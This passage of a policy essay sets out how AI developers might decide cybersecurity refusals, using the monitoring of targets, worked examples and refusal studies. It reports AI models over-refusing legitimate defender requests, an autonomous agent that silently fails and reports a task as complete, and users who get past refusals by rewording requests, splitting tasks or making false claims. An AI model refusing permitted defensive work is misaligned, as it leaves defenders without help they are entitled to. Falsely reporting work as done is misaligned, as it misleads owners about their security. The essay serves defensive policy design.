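3. Rate the target's monitoring, and record how much confidence the rating deserves.
4. Decide which way monitoring counts. Help that gets attackers further does more harm where monitoring is weak. Help with hiding or speed tends to do more extra harm where monitoring is strong. Protective help is worth more where monitoring is weak.
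5. Weigh the consequence of a successful attack and the uplift that the model would provide.
6. Check the user's authorisation and the value of the help to defenders.
7. Answer, answer in general terms, ask for verification, or decline.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* counts the likelihood of detection as part of a request's offensive risk. Its main example compares two requests to make a program start automatically, one on a network appliance and the other on a Windows computer. MITRE ATT&CK and two other attack classifications put both requests in the same category, but the framework distinguishes between them.

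| Property | Network appliance | Windows computer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Low |
| Skill involved | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

Weaker detection on appliances was one reason for the higher risk rating. The appliance request also involves more skill and is rarer in legitimate work, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. The difference in risk might not change the decision, because the paper's most restrictive sample policy allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit, which rules out both requests. However, the benefit rating for the Windows request is debatable, because the paper elsewhere describes that request as having meaningful defensive relevance.

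At step 4, the reviewer should estimate how likely misuse is to be detected if the user has the model's help. A desktop with EDR may look like a low-risk target, but not if the user wants help evading the EDR.

A rating can be useful even when confidence in it is low. Defenders might stop 10% or 60% of dangerous attempts on an office desktop, depending on the office. If the reviewer would respond the same way at both figures, they do not need a better estimate. If not, the cautious assumption is 10% for help that gets attackers further and 60% for help that hides them, because each kind of help adds the most harm at that figure.

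Many cases can be decided at Step 5 without the monitoring rating. Withholding information that every textbook explains achieves little, whether or not the device is monitored. Good monitoring is also not enough to justify helping a stranger carry out an attack that could cut off a city's water.

The general answer in step 7 would explain how a technique works and how a system's owner could detect it, without supplying anything that can be run. The framework suggests such partial responses as a way to reduce risk while keeping some of the value. But an attacker can divide a job into many small requests that each look harmless. The paper acknowledges that judging requests one at a time can miss this, so a developer who gives general answers also has to review an account's requests over time.

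### When users describe the target themselves

Users can easily invent the information that steps 2 and 3 rely on. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* reports that three leading models refused one request but answered another that asked for identical actions, because the opening words differed. A false claim that the target has a round-the-clock security team might also change a model's answer.

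An unverified claim that a system is well monitored should barely increase a model's willingness to help. Suppose 60% of honest users can truthfully make this claim, and 20% of attackers make it too. The claim is then three times as common among honest users. If a developer rewards it, nearly all attackers will make it once they learn that it works, and it will become more common among attackers than among honest users. The claim shouldn't count against the user either, since many of the people who make it will be telling the truth.

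Sincere users can also be wrong. The US federal agency could have truthfully said that it ran EDR while an alert went unread for more than two weeks. Professional testers also make mistakes about targets. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer.

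A claim of poor monitoring is more believable than one of good monitoring, because it can only hurt the person who makes it if the rule is stricter for poorly monitored systems. But acting on the claim would penalise honesty, since an owner who admits that nobody watches a gateway would get a worse answer than one who says nothing. A developer can avoid this by using the typical monitoring rating for that class of device and treating the owner's admission only as a reason to give protective help.

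### Collecting logs from a firewall

An administrator asks how to collect a firewall's logs and store them on another machine. Answering would help protect the firewall, which is a type of system with poor monitoring. A rule that simply treated poor monitoring as a reason to refuse would block this request and prevent the administrator from getting help to improve the monitoring.

An intruder might learn from the answer what a firewall records, but the manufacturer's manual probably explains that anyway. The model should answer in full without asking for proof of identity. Better monitoring wouldn't change this decision, though it would make the help less valuable. If the user then asks how to delete or falsify the records, they are asking for a different kind of help, and the reviewer has to start again from step 1.

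Anthropic classifies this kind of work as benign, but because Fable 5 has a large safety margin, some administrators won't get help that Anthropic would prefer to give.

### Evidence that models refuse defenders

Such refusals matter most to owners who have few other sources of help. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. An organisation that saved money on its equipment is unlikely to have a large security team. Martin also reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Refusals add to that imbalance, though they are only one possible reason for it.

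*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response, but none about log analysis. The models would probably have helped the administrator collect the firewall's logs but might have refused to help secure the firewall.

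Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't help. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The statements seem to have caused some of the refusals, although a few requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A model has good reason to ignore a claim it can't check, but treating the claim as a sign of guilt penalises honest defenders for explaining themselves.

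The exact rates are unreliable. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with software that looked for set phrases, and in a sample of 200 responses, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain, so the figure for malware analysis could be especially inflated. The models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) also date from 2024. Axios's report of high refusal rates for defenders in 2026 suggests that the problem persists, but it doesn't give comparable figures.

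A British trial gives some idea of what defenders lose when models refuse. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how nine government organisations used leading models to search their public code for vulnerabilities. In a month they recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per finding. The organisations fixed all the critical ones. Some of the rest were already known and covered by other safeguards.

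The trial covered public code, so it doesn't establish how much models would help the owner of a gateway or a controller. The models also produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so a small waterworks with one overworked engineer might benefit much less from the same tools than a government department did.

Even so, the likely benefit is large enough that clearly protective requests should pass at step 1, before a poor monitoring rating can count against them.

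### An authorised assessment of industrial controllers

An engineer says a waterworks has authorised a security assessment of its controllers, and asks the model to help find and test weaknesses. Unlike the request for firewall logs, this one could directly help an attacker get further. The controllers' monitoring is probably poor, an attack could affect the water supply, and an ordinary intruder may lack the industrial skills the model would provide. Steps 3 to 5 therefore all give reasons for caution.

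Step 6, by contrast, favours helping. The owner has few other ways to find out whether the controllers are safe, and a genuine assessment could prevent the attack that the model's developer is worried about. But so far the only evidence of authorisation is a sentence in the request. The model should ask for verification and, in the meantime, help the engineer with work that would be of little use to an attacker, such as listing equipment, planning the assessment and deciding who has to approve each stage.

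Once the developer has verified the engineer's authority, the model should help within the limits of the approved test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI still monitors approved security users when it gives them a version of its model that refuses fewer cyber requests. This monitoring gives the developer some chance of noticing if an approved user targets somebody else's controllers.

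Better monitoring at the waterworks would not change the answer. The developer would still need verification, because the potential harm and the technique are enough to justify it. But monitoring does affect the precautions. If nothing on the network would reveal that a test had gone wrong, someone should watch the pumps during the test and have the authority to stop it.

Verification is hardest for the owners who most need an assessment. A small utility may have no security certificate, no formal testing programme and nobody with time to apply for verification. A developer can make this easier by accepting simpler evidence for less intrusive work, or by approving a testing firm that serves many small utilities. Otherwise, a rule meant to protect weak targets could prevent them from being tested.

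### A working exploit for an unnamed appliance

A user asks for code that exploits a flaw in a network appliance, but doesn't say which appliance or who owns it. Knowing the class of device is enough to roughly rate its monitoring as poor. Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk dual use for any device.

A user's claim that the appliance sends its logs to a staffed security team should hardly affect the decision, even if it is true, because an exploit usually works on every copy of a product that has the same flaw. If 10,000 organisations own the appliance, good monitoring at one of them covers only one of the 10,000 places where somebody could use the code. For reusable tools, the relevant monitoring rating is therefore the average across all owners.

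The model should therefore not give the exploit to an unverified user. It can still explain how to check whether an appliance is affected, how to install a patch or reduce the appliance's exposure, and which signs of a break-in to look for. An owner who wanted to know whether the device was safe would lose little by getting this answer instead.

A professional tester may need more help. Testers often have to keep clients confidential, so leaving out the product's name isn't proof of bad intent. But without the name, the developer can't check that anyone has permitted the work, so the model should ask for the product and the scope of the test before going further, even with a verified user.

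If the flaw is old and a working exploit is already public, the AI's help adds less to what an attacker can already do, so there is less reason to refuse. This could change whether the AI should help some users, but better monitoring of the target system could not.

### Hidden access on three targets

In the remaining example, someone asks for help with persistence on the desktop, the VPN gateway and the pump controller. This request combines two kinds of help, because keeping access gets an attacker further and hiding it makes defenders less likely to stop the attack.

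| Target | How monitoring counts | Unverified user who wants working instructions | Approved tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with EDR | Strong monitoring makes help with hiding more harmful | Decline | Answer, if the owner wants to know whether staff would notice |
| VPN gateway | Weak monitoring makes help with keeping access more harmful | Decline | Answer, if someone can find and remove the access afterwards |
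| Pump controller | Weak monitoring adds to a concern that already exists because of the water supply | Decline | Answer only if the approval covers critical infrastructure |

All three unverified users get the same answer, for different reasons. A developer who considered only how weak the monitoring was would see the desktop as the safest of the three and overlook the harm that help with evading EDR could do.

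The gateway also shows why help with hiding and help with keeping a program running need separate estimates of uplift. An intruder needs little help to hide on a device that records little, but the framework's assessors considered keeping a program running on a closed appliance to be expert work. A model could therefore provide considerable uplift on the gateway even if it did not help the intruder hide.

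Users who want to understand persistence in order to find it should get a general answer for all three devices. Weak monitoring is a reason to tell these users more. The gateway's owner arguably deserves the most detail, because the gateway has no EDR to search for persistence.

Weak monitoring is most likely to make the answer stricter in milder cases. Suppose an unverified user asks for help making an ordinary maintenance program restart by itself after a power cut. On a desktop this is routine, and the model should help. On a gateway the request is less common and takes more skill to fulfil, and the program would leave fewer traces if the user were lying about it. A developer could reasonably have the model answer the first request in full and the second in general terms. Monitoring alone might not justify the different answers, but it can decide the matter when the other considerations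 are closely balanced.

### Whether good monitoring should ever relax a rule

A rule that is strict about weak targets could seem to permit attacks on protected ones. If a model refuses to help attack the gateway "because nobody is watching it", a user might conclude that attacking the desktop is acceptable. The desktop's owner would object, especially in an office where nobody reads the alerts at night.

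A developer can set a minimum level of caution for each technique and type of user, whatever the target. The developer may then raise that level if the target is poorly monitored, but must not lower it because the target is well monitored. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks lets assessors raise a provisional rating but not lower it.

The disadvantage is that owners who have paid for good monitoring get no easier access in return. They can still benefit indirectly. If the developer decides a technique is safe enough to allow more widely, it can relax the general rule and keep the old one for classes of device with poor monitoring. The developer would then have to justify the change with evidence about the technique, without assuming that someone else will stop the attack.

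A refusal that cites the target's poor monitoring shows an attacker what to write next time. A better refusal would explain how the user can get verified and which parts of the task the model can help with now.

### Comparison with a list of sensitive targets

An automated filter has to judge millions of requests quickly, and seven steps may be too many for it. If it had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it would get all seven right for fewer than half of the requests. Many of those mistakes wouldn't affect the final answer, but some would.

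Experts also struggle with these distinctions. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* reports that annotators disagreed about how much skill one request involved and calls estimates of legitimate use highly subjective. It also leaves open how a filter should produce the ratings automatically.

The obvious alternative to a monitoring rating is a short list of sensitive targets, such as power grids, water systems and payment networks. A filter would only have to check whether a request concerns something on the list. Reviewers can easily audit such a rule, and it picks out the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. It would also catch many of the cases that a monitoring rating is meant to catch, since many industrial controllers are dangerous and poorly monitored.

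However, the list would miss an ordinary company's VPN gateway and any target the user didn't name. It could also block a waterworks engineer who wants to install a patch. A filter based on words such as "water" or "controller" would probably repeat a pattern that Campbell and colleagues found with attack vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of those without them, even though defenders wrote all of the requests.

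Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests about industrial controllers, 100 of them from attackers. A simple list stops 90 of the attackers but also blocks 5% of the honest requests, or 4,995. A finer rule stops only 80 attackers but blocks 2% of the honest requests, or 1,998. The finer rule therefore spares about 300 honest users for each additional attacker it lets through. That tradeoff would be good if the attackers wanted help with minor nuisances, but far too dangerous if any of them could shut off a city's water.

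For the most dangerous targets, the simple list is the better choice for the filter, provided that protective tasks are exempt. For other targets, the filter could combine the technique with a few broad classes of device and leave the full seven steps to the people who write its rules, review samples of its decisions and hear appeals. They have more time and can ask the user for more information.

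### Signs that a rule is failing

The first sign that a rule is too strict is usually that users can't get help with maintenance, such as installing patches, collecting logs, restoring backups or replacing old equipment. Developers can test for this with pairs of protective requests that differ only in the device. If the model refuses more often when the device is a gateway than when it is a desktop, the gateway's poor monitoring rating is counting against defenders.

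Other signs are easier to miss. Users may learn to leave out their job and their authorisation, which gives the developer less information for step 6. The results from the student competition would encourage them to do this. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an autonomous defensive agent may fail silently after a refusal and report the task as complete. The owner would then believe the system was secure although the work was unfinished.

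A rule can also be too lax because a reviewer assumed that someone was monitoring the target. Developers should record this assumption with the decision, because the mistake is hard to find later otherwise. They should then check whether the decision would have been different without the assumption. If many decisions would have changed, the rule depends too heavily on monitoring that the developer has never seen.

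Patterns across requests can reveal the same failure. Several unrelated accounts might describe their security teams in identical words, or a user who claimed to own a monitored desktop might later ask questions that make sense only for a gateway. An incident report may also show later that the EDR was running but nobody was on duty.

Developers are more likely to learn that a model refused a defender than that it helped an attacker, because defenders complain about refusals and attackers don't report the help they got. Successful attacks are also least likely to be discovered on poorly monitored systems. A developer who adjusted the rules only in response to known problems would therefore tend to relax them too far, especially for those systems.

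### When to redo a rating

AISI published its results from the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day. Peter Haigh writes in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, and says organisations may need to review risks they had accepted as manageable. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports the same warning, and notes that none of the NCSC's advice is new but that the agency wants organisations to act faster.

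The NCSC was addressing organisations that defend networks, but an AI developer's ratings depend on many of the same facts, so a rating from 2025 deserves the same suspicion.

The test had no security team responding to the attack, so it gave little reason to revise estimates of how often people notice an intruder. But it provided strong evidence that hardened systems are easier to break into than before, and that defenders may have only hours to act. A reviewer should therefore reconsider how often attackers get far enough to cause harm and whether staff would still respond in time. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC similarly thinks the latest models could perhaps compromise some UK business networks and that the attacks would probably be detectable. Detection would help only if defenders responded quickly enough.

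Outside test results may arrive too late to be the only trigger for redoing a model's ratings, so a developer should redo them before release, using its own tests. Constantin reports that AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, before the model's release. According to Thesis9, OpenAI published its own safety documentation for the model on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's results came out. A developer who waited for those results would have released the model under old ratings.

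Several other events should also prompt a review:

- Manufacturers start to supply useful logs with a class of appliance, or a regulation such as the US grid standard takes effect.
- An investigation finds that attackers defeated a kind of monitoring that the developer had rated as good.
- A new model becomes much better at avoiding detection, or much faster.
- Models that anyone can download gain an ability that only restricted models had before.

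The NCSC expects openly available models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to those of the two Astra models during 2027. Attacks could then become more common, but attackers would need less help from a restricted model, so refusing them would prevent less harm. Defenders would need the restricted model's help more. A developer might reasonably relax some rules at that point, even though the danger to unmonitored systems had grown.

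If an old internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the NCSC advises its owner to plan to replace or remove it, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. An owner who follows this advice will have to ask how intruders keep access to such a device, where to look for them and how to remove them. The device's poor rating makes those questions more likely to be legitimate, and the model should answer them in as much detail as it can without supplying a working attack.
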